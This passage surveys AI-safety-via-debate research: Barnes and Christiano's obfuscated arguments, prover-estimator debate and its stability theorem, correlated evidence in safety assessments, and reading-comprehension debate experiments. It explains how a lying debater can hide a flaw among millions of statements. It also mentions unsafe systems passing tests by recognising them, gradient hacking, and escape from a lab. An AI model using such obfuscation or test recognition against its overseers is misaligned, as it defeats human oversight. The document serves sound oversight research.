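Barnes and Christiano use factoring to illustrate the problem. Suppose N is the product of two random primes of about 300 digits each. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows N isn't prime. Finding the two factors is much harder, and RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can do it efficiently.

Alice nevertheless claims that N is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, so she splits the numbers up to the square root into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these two statements is false. If he could reliably tell which, he could keep halving the range until he found the factor and broke the encryption. If he guesses, he has to guess right about 1,000 times in a row. After one wrong guess, the debate is about a range that has no factor, and Alice can win by telling the truth.

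Bob can offer his own argument, a proof that the fast test works. Alice replies that some step is wrong, but she can't say which. The judge now has two long arguments, and each debater says the other's contains an error. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument is right, but so is nearly every step in Alice's.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat debate. Bob might persuade the judge that a mistake in his proof would be easy to find, while a factor of N would be hard to find. The judge would then count only Alice's failure to find a flaw as evidence. Barnes and Christiano worry more about obfuscated arguments that look like honest ones, and they give a general method for constructing them.

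To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true as far as either debater knows. She then argues for two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of the two statements is false, but nobody can tell which. If A is false, it is the first, because logicians count "if A, then F" as true whenever A is false. If A is true, it is the second. Alice can split each statement the same way, and after 20 rounds she has more than a million statements, only one of which is false.

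The recipe also works for research claims. F could be "this agenda will scale", and A could be "the method changes models' goals, not only their behavior in tests". Suppose Bob has seen many similar methods fail and is rightly confident that F is false. He can't infer from this whether A is true, so he doesn't know which statement to attack. A also sounds like something an honest debater would say, as the recipe requires.

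### What the physics debates showed

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that optimal play might take too much computation. Barnes and Christiano found that people could create this problem in ordinary language. As far as they could tell, someone could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, including puzzles about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early branches, nobody could easily say which half of the argument contained the mistake, and finding it seemed to require looking at every statement.

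Honest arguments were also long, and an error in any one of many statements could undermine the conclusion. In two honest arguments that the team partly worked out, the largest disagreement about a final statement was between probabilities of 96% and about 100%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

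This evidence comes from a small group of people who were trying to break their own method. When a commenter asked whether other experts could find the flaws, Barnes said the team had not tested this systematically. It was also less clear how much the tactic helped in free-form debates, where a liar has many other ways to cause confusion. The debates showed that skilled people can build such arguments for physics puzzles, but not how often AI systems would learn to build them when developers reward them for winning.

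### Only arguments short enough to write out

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only claims in a class called MA, which is far smaller than PSPACE as far as anyone knows. The letters stand for Merlin and Arthur, an all-powerful wizard who writes a proof and a king who checks it. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if it meets two conditions:

- When the answer is "yes", there is a proof of polynomial length that a polynomial-time judge, who may toss coins, will very probably accept.
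- When the answer is "no", the judge will very probably reject any proof.

MA is therefore like NP, the class where a judge checks a single supporting text, except that the judge can use randomness. The rounds of argument that raised debate from NP to PSPACE no longer provide a comparable gain. If Bob can't tell where a flaw is, he can find it only by checking steps at random, which works only if the argument is small enough to check nearly all of it. Barnes and Christiano note that in that case the debaters could write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through them.

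They describe this limit as an analogy, and it still allows arguments too long for a person to read, as long as those arguments are small compared with the computation used in training. They also mention an exception for very large arguments, which can be checked at random if they are robust, meaning that the conclusion is right unless the argument contains many flaws.

Doubly-efficient debate accepts the limit and makes Alice write everything out. A later protocol from the same researchers relies on the exception.

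### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Bob an easier job. He doesn't have to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, and she has to show that his numbers are wrong. Alice is the "prover" and Bob the "estimator", and the debate goes like this:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. The protocol draws "true" or "false" at random with that probability. Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
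2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into parts, and an agreed rule gives the answer to the whole from the answers to the parts.
3. Bob gives a probability for each part. It can depend on the answers already drawn for earlier parts.
4. The protocol draws an answer for each part using Bob's probabilities and applies the rule. On average, this gives the probability for the whole claim that Bob's new numbers imply. If it differs from his earlier number in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference, and if it differs in the other direction, she loses.
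5. Alice picks one of the parts. It becomes the current claim, and they return to step 2 with higher stakes.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides the current claim. Alice gains or loses depending on how far Bob's last probability was from the judge's answer, and in which direction.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

In the factoring example, Bob can give a 50% probability to the statement that the first range has no factor. If that statement is drawn as true, he gives 0% to the same statement about the second range, and if it is drawn as false, he gives 100%. His numbers then imply that N isn't prime, although he doesn't know where the factor is. Alice doesn't know either, so she can't tell whether 50% is too high or too low, and on average she gains nothing. If Bob could only give 50% for each range separately, his numbers would imply a 25% chance that N is prime. Barnes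 and Christiano had already added conditional answers to their own rules for this reason.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares the situation to code review. If a programmer puts all the logic for a task into one giant function, it is probably full of bugs, but perhaps neither the programmer nor the reviewer knows where they are. Under the new protocol, the reviewer can express those doubts without locating any of the bugs.

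### Why honesty should pay

The protocol's guarantees depend on two numbers. The depth d is the number of rounds in which Alice splits a claim. The stability constant ρ limits how much larger Bob's error about a whole claim can be than his errors about its parts.

*Completeness* means that if Alice answers the main claim and all the parts correctly, and her decompositions have a constant of at most ρ, then her average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, however much he can compute. *Soundness* means that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward to roughly 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, which is about zero if she always lies. This Bob needs more computation than Alice, but the proof limits how many times more.

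Completeness works because the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. Suppose that ρ is 4 and d is 2, and that the main claim is true but Bob gives it only 36%. His error is 64 percentage points. To stay consistent, he has to be wrong about the parts as well, but with a constant of 4 he may need an error of only 16 points on each part. In the next round he may need only 4 points. Sooner or later his numbers have to meet the truth, because the judge decides the last claim. Alice always says his number is too low, and she collects when it jumps:

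| Where Bob's numbers return to the truth | Size of the jump | Stakes | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.64 | 1/16 | 0.04 |
| Second round | 0.16 | 1/4 | 0.04 |
| Judge's decision | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

Bob's lie also makes Alice less likely to win the draw at the start, but that draw is worth only 1/64, so he saves 0.01 and loses 0.04.

For soundness, suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a part and says his probability is too low, she gains 0.1 times the stakes in the nine cases out of ten where the part is true and loses 0.9 times the stakes in the other, so her average gain is zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do about as well against cleverer strategies by choosing probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth.

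Their proof gives Bob access to everything Alice can compute. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that any result of this kind requires something like "B knows what A knows". A lab that used a new model as Alice and an older, weaker one as Bob wouldn't get the guarantee.

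### What stability means

The main theorem in the first version of the paper contained an error. The July 2026 revision corrects it and changes the definition of stability.

The original definition looked at Bob's probability for each part given the answers to the earlier parts. It required that if all these conditional probabilities were nearly right, the probability of the whole would be even closer to the truth. The constant was therefore below 1, and errors shrank from one level to the next. The corrected definition looks at Bob's overall probability for each part:

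|Bob's implied probability for the whole − truth| ≤ ρ · (largest |Bob's overall probability for a part − truth|)

where the truth is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one.

The change matters when Bob's errors occur together. Suppose 90 studies all correctly find that a drug works, the rule is to go with the majority, and Bob says there is a 10% chance that all 90 are wrong. His overall probabilities for each study and for the conclusion are all off by 10 points. Under the old definition, Bob was far from nearly right, because once the first study comes out wrong, he gives all the others a 0% chance of being right. But that happens in only a tenth of the draws, so he can make this mistake with little penalty. The same reasoning shows that the corrected constant can't be below 1 for any rule whose result depends on the parts, so errors don't shrink.

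Small errors about the parts of a claim usually grow into larger errors about the whole. Suppose a claim is true only when all q of its parts are true, and they all are. Bob can say that exactly one part is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. His probability for each part is then off by only 1/q, but he is completely wrong about the whole claim, so the error has grown by a factor of q.

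A majority is much more forgiving. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of the literature on a drug, with a constant of 4. That is the constant if, say, 60 of 90 studies support the drug. To reduce this to a tie, Bob has to say that 15 of the 60 are wrong. If he chooses them at random, he is off by 25 points on each of the 60 studies and by 100 points on the conclusion. The closer the vote, the larger the constant:

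| Rule | Constant | Guaranteed reward at depth 2 | At depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, with 90 of 90 studies in favour | 2 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2,048 |
| Majority, 60 of 90 | 4 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 4.2 million |
| Majority, 50 of 90 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 billion |
| All of 10 parts must hold | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 billion |
| Majority, 46 of 90 | 46 | 1 in 97,000 | 1 in 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| All of 90 parts must hold | 90 | 1 in 729,000 | 1 in 3 × 10²¹ |

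### How many debates would training need?

An honest Alice is guaranteed a payoff of only 1/ρ^(d+1), while a lying Alice gets about zero. That difference is the only guaranteed incentive for honesty in training. With ρ = 4 and a depth of d = 10, it is about one four-millionth of the stakes in the last round.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate the number of debates needed for a useful training signal as roughly the inverse of this difference, which here is about 4 million. If other influences move Alice's reward up and down by amounts close to the full stakes, averaging them out takes many more debates, about 18 trillion, because the number grows with the square of that inverse.

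Even so, debate can greatly reduce the work of checking a stable argument. If each statement splits into 90 parts at each of ten levels, the argument has about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ leaf statements, and 4 million debates would be a tiny fraction of the work of checking them all. But if all the parts have to hold, the constant equals the number of parts, and debate saves no work because training takes at least as many debates as there are leaf statements.

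Alice could keep the depth low by splitting each claim into many parts. With 100 parts per round, three rounds are enough to reach a million statements, and at a constant of 4 the guaranteed reward would be 1 in 256. But more parts mean more computation for Bob, who in the proof tracks a probability for every combination of answers to them. There are 1,024 combinations for ten parts and about 6 × 10²⁹ for 99. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat the number of parts as a small constant. The proof gives an upper limit on the computation Bob needs, and a trained Bob might need much less.

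The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to find Bob. It shows that a good Bob exists and isn't too large, but it constructs his strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. Training has to find him instead. Since his best probabilities depend on how Alice plays, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating him several times for each update to her.

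Guan and Hou (2026) tried this without success in *When Debate Fails*. They trained small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play both roles on questions about long reading passages, while stronger models decided the final statements. In the smallest version, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and Alice's behavior hardly changed from the original model's. In a sample debate, Alice split a claim into parts that had little to do with it, and Bob gave nearly everything about 50% even though he could read the passage.

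Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training. Their evidence doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the models were too weak for the task. They acknowledge that the models were small and the debates shallow, and that they never tested obfuscated arguments. Current models are far better at breaking down an argument. But this setting was easier than a research dispute, because the researchers could train Bob directly on a stronger model's verdicts about the parts.

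### True but delicate arguments

Stability matters only for completeness. If Alice's argument is unstable, Bob can still stop her from gaining by lying, but he may also be able to stop her when she is telling the truth.

Suppose the developers set the stakes for a constant of 4 and a depth of 2, and Alice has a correct argument for an alignment agenda in which every claim rests on 20 parts that all have to be true. Bob says the main claim is certainly false. To support this, he needs an error of only 5 percentage points on each part, and only a quarter of a point on each of that part's own 20 parts. When the judge confirms the last statement, Alice gains 0.0025, almost as little as a liar would, although she has told the truth throughout. She would have gained 1/64, or about 0.0156, if Bob had told the truth, so he does better by lying.

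Many arguments about alignment have this form. Version (a) of the scaling claim says that *every* model up to level C rarely misbehaves, so a single exception makes it false. The most direct argument for it lists the ways the method could fail and rules out each one. If the list omits one, the conclusion doesn't follow. An argument that a model can't escape from a lab's computers is similar, because the model could escape through a single unguarded exit.

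Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that when the parts are fuzzy judgements, an argument that depends on tiny changes in their probabilities is unreliable anyway. They point out that scientists who combine the results of many studies routinely drop one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. Their argument is a good reason to distrust a chain of 20 debatable judgements, but a weaker reason to distrust a chain in which each step is nearly certain, as in a mathematical proof.

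Alice may be able to find a more stable argument. If researchers made 30 predictions about how the method would behave in larger models and 27 came true, she could propose the rule that the agenda scales if most of the predictions came true. The constant is then only 2.25. But the guarantee also requires the rule to give the right answer whenever each prediction is judged correctly, and a method can pass 27 of the 30 tests and still fail at level C. The strict argument avoids this error but is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a stable argument is possible when there is enough independent evidence for each human judgement, which is a demanding condition for research where the studies share methods and models.

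In a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She said it doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano had started with. In her view, the difficulty had always been to accept honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and a protocol that excludes every argument in which errors can accumulate doesn't do this. She didn't see soundness as the difficulty, because a judge can get it by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading.

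She saw two ways debate might still work. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to build for most claims or because there is usually a short, stable argument for the truth. The honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Second, somebody might design a protocol that shows whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there was one. They would know this for a proof about a primality test, but not for a list of possible factors.

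Irving agreed with her. He said later experiments on debate had been too underpowered to detect the problem, and he hoped to see more debates between people, as well as datasets designed to provoke obfuscation. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case that Buhl and colleagues proposed, disagreed with her in part. He thought anyone who had seen obfuscation as a threat to soundness should find the result significant. He suggested testing how often stable arguments exist with questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", where the debaters can see the textbook and the judge can't. A dishonest debater could describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau admitted it's unclear what independent evidence for that would look like. It's also unclear what independent evidence would look like for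 much of the research taste used to judge an agenda.

### A simpler protocol with the same limit

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, present a protocol that handles the same problems and is much easier to follow:

1. Alice splits the claim into parts and says which are true.
2. Bob calculates the stability constant for her answers. If it is above an agreed limit, she loses immediately.
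3. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each part matters to the result, and the debate continues with that part.
4. At the end, the judge decides the last statement. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

Suppose Alice says that 60 of 90 papers support a method, and that a majority is enough. If most of the papers don't support it, then at least 15 of her 60 don't. Bob can check one of the 60 at random and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her. If she says that 46 of 90 support it, a single miscounted paper may be enough to reverse the result. Bob would have to check all 46 to be sure of finding it, but he can win instead by pointing out that her argument is too sensitive to a single error.

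Bob now only has to understand how the argument fits together. He no longer needs to know which parts are false or to estimate anything. The guarantee is also stronger, because it holds for each question separately, whereas the earlier one holds on average over many questions. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

The computation required is about the same. At each level, Bob has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false part, so one run of a debate with d levels has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of exposing a false claim. If ρ is 4 and d is 10, that minimum is about one in a million, and it takes up to 4.8 million runs to expose the claim with 99% probability.

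Li and colleagues then prove that no other protocol can do much better as long as human judgement remains a black box. If every split in Alice's argument has a constant of at least 4 and the leaf statements are all different, getting the right answer 95% of the time at depth 10 takes at least 940,000 queries to the black box, counting both Bob's and the judge's. This holds even when Bob is honest and does all he can to help. So the new protocol doesn't relax the stability condition, and the proof shows why no other protocol of the same kind will either.

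The same limit applies when a single AI has to convince a judge. Chen and colleagues, who study this case, cite a proof that it can't be done efficiently when the result depends on every answer from the black box being right. Their own method works when the result stays the same even if a small share of the answers change. If at least 1% of the answers must be wrong to change the result, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a wrong answer when the result has been changed. Spot checks can therefore do much of what an opponent does when the argument is robust, although Chen and colleagues need the whole procedure fixed in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice build her argument as she goes. An opponent helps most against a fragile argument when he knows where the flaw is, but obfuscation hides the flaw's location from him.

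To get past the limit, researchers would have to use some structure in human judgement. Chen and colleagues' method needs only one query when the answers in the black box follow a simple kind of polynomial, but nobody has shown that people's opinions about research follow one. Li and colleagues think it implausible that methods like Shamir's, which need the computation written out, could be adapted to human judgement. They leave open whether a weaker assumption would help, or whether Bob could exploit the limits on what Alice can compute.

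## Can debate weigh many uncertain pieces of evidence that depend on one another?

A debate follows one line of argument down to one statement, but the case for an alignment agenda usually depends on many. Its supporters might cite a dozen tests on existing models, a few experiments on models with planted flaws, a rough theory and some predictions that came true. None of these proves much alone, so a judge who examines only one learns little about what they show together.

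### Attacking one item in a summary

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a remedy in which one debater summarises all the evidence and the other can challenge any part of the summary, until they are arguing about a single consideration. The debaters can also say how confident they are in each point, so that nobody loses just for citing weak evidence. If Alice says a test slightly favours the agenda, Bob has to show that the test is even weaker evidence than she said.

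Irving and colleagues limited their claim that debate can weigh many pieces of evidence to cases where the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition. The judge can then check how the items combine, so if the total is false, at least one item must be false and Bob can attack it, as in the prime-counting game. If the judge can't check how the items combine, the summary may be false even when every item is true. Irving and colleagues also thought that the judge might need to understand the mechanics of probabilistic reasoning, and that otherwise a debater might be unable to convince the judge that the reasoning was sound.

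Even addition can be difficult in a debate. To debate the average of a large data set, the debaters repeatedly halve it, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of its size. For 10,000 test transcripts, this takes 14 rounds. In each round, the debaters need to know the average of each half and describe the halves in a way the judge understands.

Barnes and colleagues found a way to cheat at addition when the debaters can count small sets exactly but only estimate large ones. Suppose a lab has 1,024 batches of transcripts. Both debaters know the total number of failures, and Alice understates it by 8. For each half of the batches, she lowers her honest estimate by half of what she needs to hide. Bob also has only estimates, so he has to guess which half to dispute. If the eight missing failures are in eight different batches, ten guesses lead him to one of those batches only 0.8%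 of the time.

### Probabilities for dependent answers

Barnes and Christiano had debaters put probabilities on their answers, since honest experts are often unsure. Encouraging honest probabilities requires a *scoring rule*, a formula that compares a stated probability with what turns out to be true. One common rule counts true as 1 and false as 0, and sets the penalty to the square of the difference between that number and the stated probability. If a debater believes a claim is 75% likely to be true, saying 95% instead of 75% raises their expected penalty from 0.19 to 0.23.

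Scoring the probabilities debaters give works for one answer at a time, but it can fail to capture how answers depend on each other. Suppose Alice cites ten findings, each with an 80% chance of being right. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. If they all come from one method that is either sound or worthless, the chance is 80%. An honest debater would give each finding 80% in both cases, so a debater who knows about the shared method would get the same score as one who has never thought of it.

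Barnes and Christiano dealt with this dependence by letting debaters make an answer conditional on earlier answers, as Bob can in prover-estimator debate. He gives the first finding a probability of 80%, and each of the others 100% if the first is right and 0% if it is wrong. These numbers describe the dependence exactly, but Bob has to know about it to give them. Fully describing how ten yes-or-no answers might depend on each other takes 1,023 probabilities.

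### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, one of debate's inventors, argue that research papers on alignment will always depend on each other to some extent, and that debate has no good way to handle this. They are concerned about the overall safety assessment, which is an estimate, based on a whole body of research, of how likely a new AI system is to be safe. A lab would use it to decide whether to deploy the system. They think the assessment can be badly overconfident even if every paper behind it is correct within its stated uncertainty.

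Errors in the papers may be correlated because AI research agents often share weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), data and training methods. If developers trained several agents against the same reward model, a program that scores their work, they may all have learned its biases. Human reviewers also share biases, and researchers borrow each other's methods and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for AI-generated research, partly because there will be so much of it. A body of 1,000 papers contains 499,500 pairs that might share a mistake.

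They imagine ten papers which each give evidence that a new system isn't scheming, but which all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. Their example has no numbers, but suppose each paper reports a test that comes out positive 90% of the time if the system is safe and 30% of the time if it isn't. All ten tests are positive. Each result favours "safe" by 3 to 1, so if the tests are independent, together they favour it by 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. Someone who started at even odds should then be 99.998% sure that the system is safe.

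Now suppose that all ten tests rest on one assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, unsafe systems also test positive 90% of the time, perhaps because they can recognise this kind of test. The chance of ten positive results is then:

- 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, if the system is safe
- 0.8 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 7%, if it is unsafe

The evidence therefore favours "safe" by only 5 to 1. If we start from even odds, the chance that the system is unsafe is now 1 in 6 rather than about 1 in 59,000, although nobody has misreported a result.

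More papers of the same kind would hardly change this. Five of them give odds of 4.9 to 1, and a hundred still give 5 to 1, because the 20% chance that the assumption is false stays the same however many papers rely on it. It helps much more if the papers rest on different assumptions:

| Ten positive papers | Odds in favour of "safe" | Probability, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| All share one doubtful assumption | 5 to 1 | 83% |
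| Two separate assumptions, five papers each | 24 to 1 | 96% |
| Five separate assumptions, two papers each | 497 to 1 | 99.8% |
| A separate assumption for each paper | 2,041 to 1 | 99.95% |
| No doubt about any assumption | 59,049 to 1 | 99.998% |

The fourth row also shows why careful papers aren't enough. Suppose each of the ten papers that share one assumption allows for the 20% doubt and reports odds of 2.1 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. Each paper is right about its own evidence, but a reader who multiplies the ten results together gets 2,041 to 1, when the correct answer is still 5 to 1.

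The example is harsh in treating the tests as worthless when the shared assumption fails. If unsafe systems instead tested positive 60% of the time in that case, the ten papers would still favour "safe" by about 287 to 1. So the damage depends on both how likely the assumption is to fail and how badly it fails.

### What can Bob attack?

In a debate about these papers, Alice claims in her summary that ten tests each favour "safe" by 3 to 1, giving combined odds of 59,049 to 1. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so each paper contributes 0.48 (in base-10 logarithms) and the total is 4.77. The right total is 0.70, or odds of about 5 to 1. Bob won't find the excess 4.07 by examining the papers one at a time, because every test came out as reported and would favour "safe" by 3 to 1 if the assumption held.

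If Alice and Bob argue about how much the seventh paper should move the odds, the answer depends on which of the other papers the judge has already counted. The first paper counted moves the odds from 1:1 to 2.1:1, and the tenth moves them from 4.999:1 to 5.000:1.

Bob has a good reply because the 2018 rules let him challenge any part of the summary. He can deny that the papers are independent and name the assumption they share. The judge can probably check that all ten rely on it, but the debaters then have to argue about how likely it is to be false. If the chance is 20%, the odds are 5 to 1. At 2% they are 50 to 1, and at 0.2% nearly 500 to 1. The odds now depend almost entirely on this estimate, which is a fuzzy judgement that experts may well disagree about.

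Bob also has to notice the assumption. Irving and colleagues suggested giving both debaters the same weights so that they would be equally strong, but a copy of Alice would probably make the same assumptions. A different model might notice more, but it might not know everything Alice knows, and the soundness proof for prover-estimator debate requires Bob to know all of it.

Training may not correct this. A judge who makes the same assumption will confirm the conclusion of every paper that depends on it. Bob would then lose whenever he doubted one of these papers and would learn to trust them.

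### Does correlation break the stability theorem?

The corrected definition of stability in prover-estimator debate already allows for correlated errors. It limits Bob's error about each part and covers every way those errors could occur together.

For example, suppose that ten papers are all right and that the rule is to accept a conclusion if more than half of the papers support it. Bob wrongly gives each paper a 10% chance of being wrong. His doubt about the conclusion depends on how he combines these doubts:

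| How Bob says the errors occur | Implied chance that the conclusion fails |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.16% |
| All ten papers are wrong together, 10% of the time | 10% |
| Five random papers are wrong together, 20% of the time | 20% |

The last row is the worst case, and it gives this argument a stability constant of 2. The July 2026 version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper shows that the constant equals the *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity from the mathematics of yes-or-no functions. To calculate it, one assigns a weight to every group of parts that would reverse the result if they all changed together. The weights of all the groups containing any one part can add up to at most 1, and the constant is the largest total weight that this allows. In the example, reversing the result takes changes to at least five of the ten papers, so the total can't exceed 10/5, or 2.

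The theorem bounds the worst case, so it holds even when the pieces of evidence are correlated. But the bound doesn't improve when they are independent. Even if the ten papers had nothing in common, a 10% doubt about each one could still mean a 20% doubt about the conclusion under the theorem's bound. Since the constant is never below 1, the worst-case doubt about the whole is never smaller than the doubt about the parts. People collect many weak pieces of evidence because together they can be stronger than any one of them, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that gain.

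The corrected version of the paper also leaves out the earlier theorem that enough independent evidence makes a stable argument possible.

Stability also can't fix a bad rule for combining the parts. If each part is a claim such as "this test came out positive", all ten are true, and the mistake is in the rule that multiplies the odds. Alice could avoid the multiplication by making each part a claim such as "this paper's conclusion is right". But the completeness guarantee applies only if she answers every part correctly, and she may get all ten wrong if she shares the papers' false assumption.

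### Drawing a map of the evidence

Bowkis and colleagues note that forecasters and people who write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) also have to combine correlated judgements. They suggest borrowing a method from safety cases, the *Bayesian belief network*, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed for this purpose in 2020. The network is a diagram in which each point is an uncertain statement, and an arrow from one point to another means that the second statement depends directly on the first. A table for each statement gives its probability under every combination of answers to the statements it depends on.

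For the ten papers, the network has a point for "the system is safe", a point for "the assumption holds" and a point for each test result. Arrows run from each of the first two points to all ten results. The network needs 42 probabilities, one for each of the first two points and four for each test. A table of every combination of the twelve yes-or-no statements would need 4,095. Once somebody has filled in the network's probabilities, a computer can calculate the 83%.

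A network would suit debate quite well. Alice could draw one to support her summary, and Bob could point to an arrow she left out. For example, he could say that papers 3 and 7 measured honesty with the same program, which is a small claim that a judge can check. Drawing the network would at least make Alice state which papers she considers independent, giving Bob something specific to attack.

Bowkis and colleagues' account of correlation suggests a serious objection to belief networks, though they don't raise it themselves. When no arrows connect two points, directly or through other points, the network treats them as independent, so a dependence that nobody has thought of makes the result overconfident. Bowkis and colleagues expect some dependencies to be unknown. They also warn that a group of papers can be dependent even if no two of them are correlated. For example, suppose someone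 tosses two fair coins and records how each lands and whether they match. Knowing one of these three facts doesn't help predict either of the others, but any two determine the third. A reviewer who compares papers two at a time would miss a dependence like this.

The dependencies can also change suddenly. Suppose the next system learns *gradient hacking*, deliberately influencing its own training. The conclusions of every paper that relied on this being impossible could then fail at once. A dependency network drawn for the previous system might have no node for gradient hacking, and the older test results would not show that one was missing.

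### Using fewer papers

Another approach is to rely on less evidence. If one experiment could show clearly whether a system was scheming, nobody would have to combine several pieces of evidence. A lab might therefore ask an AI agent to choose the few papers that matter most and base the safety assessment on those. Bowkis and colleagues object that the lab would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter. That judgement is also hard to check, and the agent may choose papers that rely on the same assumptions it does.

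They prefer a method they call *compactification*. Periodically, an agent would produce a few completely new studies designed to capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent would see only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. Developers would reward the first agent according to how accurate those predictions were. People could read the new studies carefully and would have fewer correlations to worry about.

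The scoring compares the new studies with the old conclusions rather than with the truth. If ten papers all make the same false assumption, a new study that also makes it will predict their conclusions very well. A study that exposed the assumption might score worse, because a reader who understood the study would expect some of the ten conclusions to be wrong. Compactification could still help if human reviewers are more likely to notice a doubtful assumption in one study than in ten, but the score doesn't reward the agent for making the assumption easy to notice.

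In the ten-paper example, the same effort might be better used to test the assumption itself. If one new study reduced the chance that the assumption was false from 20% to 2%, the odds would rise from 5:1 to about 50:1, while ten more papers that relied on it would barely change them. Debate might be good at identifying such studies, since Bob has an incentive to look for the assumption that would do the most damage if it were false. But the study would still have to be feasible, and an assumption about the behavior of much more capable systems may be impossible to test safely.

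Bowkis and colleagues also propose measuring how well AI agents predict sets of correlated events whose outcomes are known. This would test directly whether agents can combine dependent evidence, and researchers could compare existing oversight methods with new ones that account for correlation. But an agent could do well on such a test by learning which events have tended to occur together in the past, so a good result wouldn't show whether it could recognise an assumption that has held in every case so far but will first fail in a more capable system.

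## What have experiments shown about debating questions without checkable answers?

An experiment can show whether debate makes judges more accurate only if the researchers know the right answers. Nobody knows whether an alignment agenda will scale to models that don't exist yet, so researchers have tested debate on questions whose answers come from a text, experts' fact-checks or established scientific facts. The source matters because the honest debater may be able to prove an answer with the same evidence that lets researchers check it.

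### Answers in a text the judge can't see

The strongest results for debate come from reading comprehension. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave two AI debaters a science-fiction story of around 5,000 words and a question with two possible answers. Each debater defended one answer for three rounds in front of a judge who couldn't see the story. For comparison, some judges got no help. Others took part in *consultancy*, where they questioned a single AI adviser that had to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise.

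| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | Not tested |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. Verified quotations were leaf statements that the judge could trust, like the pixels in the handwritten-digit experiment. AI judges were less accurate when debaters argued without quotations. They were most accurate when debaters gave only quotations, so the arguments seem to have helped the liar more than the honest debater. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a liar could invent a different story in which its answer is right.

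The researchers also had models write several versions of each argument and use the most persuasive one. This made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. The debate result is encouraging because training would also push debaters to be more persuasive.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extended the comparison to nine tasks, with 128 questions each and only AI judges. On the three tasks with a hidden text, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though judges did even better when they could read the text themselves. On the other tasks, which included mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. These models are far behind today's, but the results suggest that debate helped mostly by passing on facts the judge didn't have.

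### Controversial claims with known answers

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. Their 68 judges were ordinary people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. The 121 claims came from a data set in which experts had checked each claim against journal articles. Each judge gave an answer, went through a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o, and answered again. The AI systems could cite relevant sources. There were 448 sessions of each kind:

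| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

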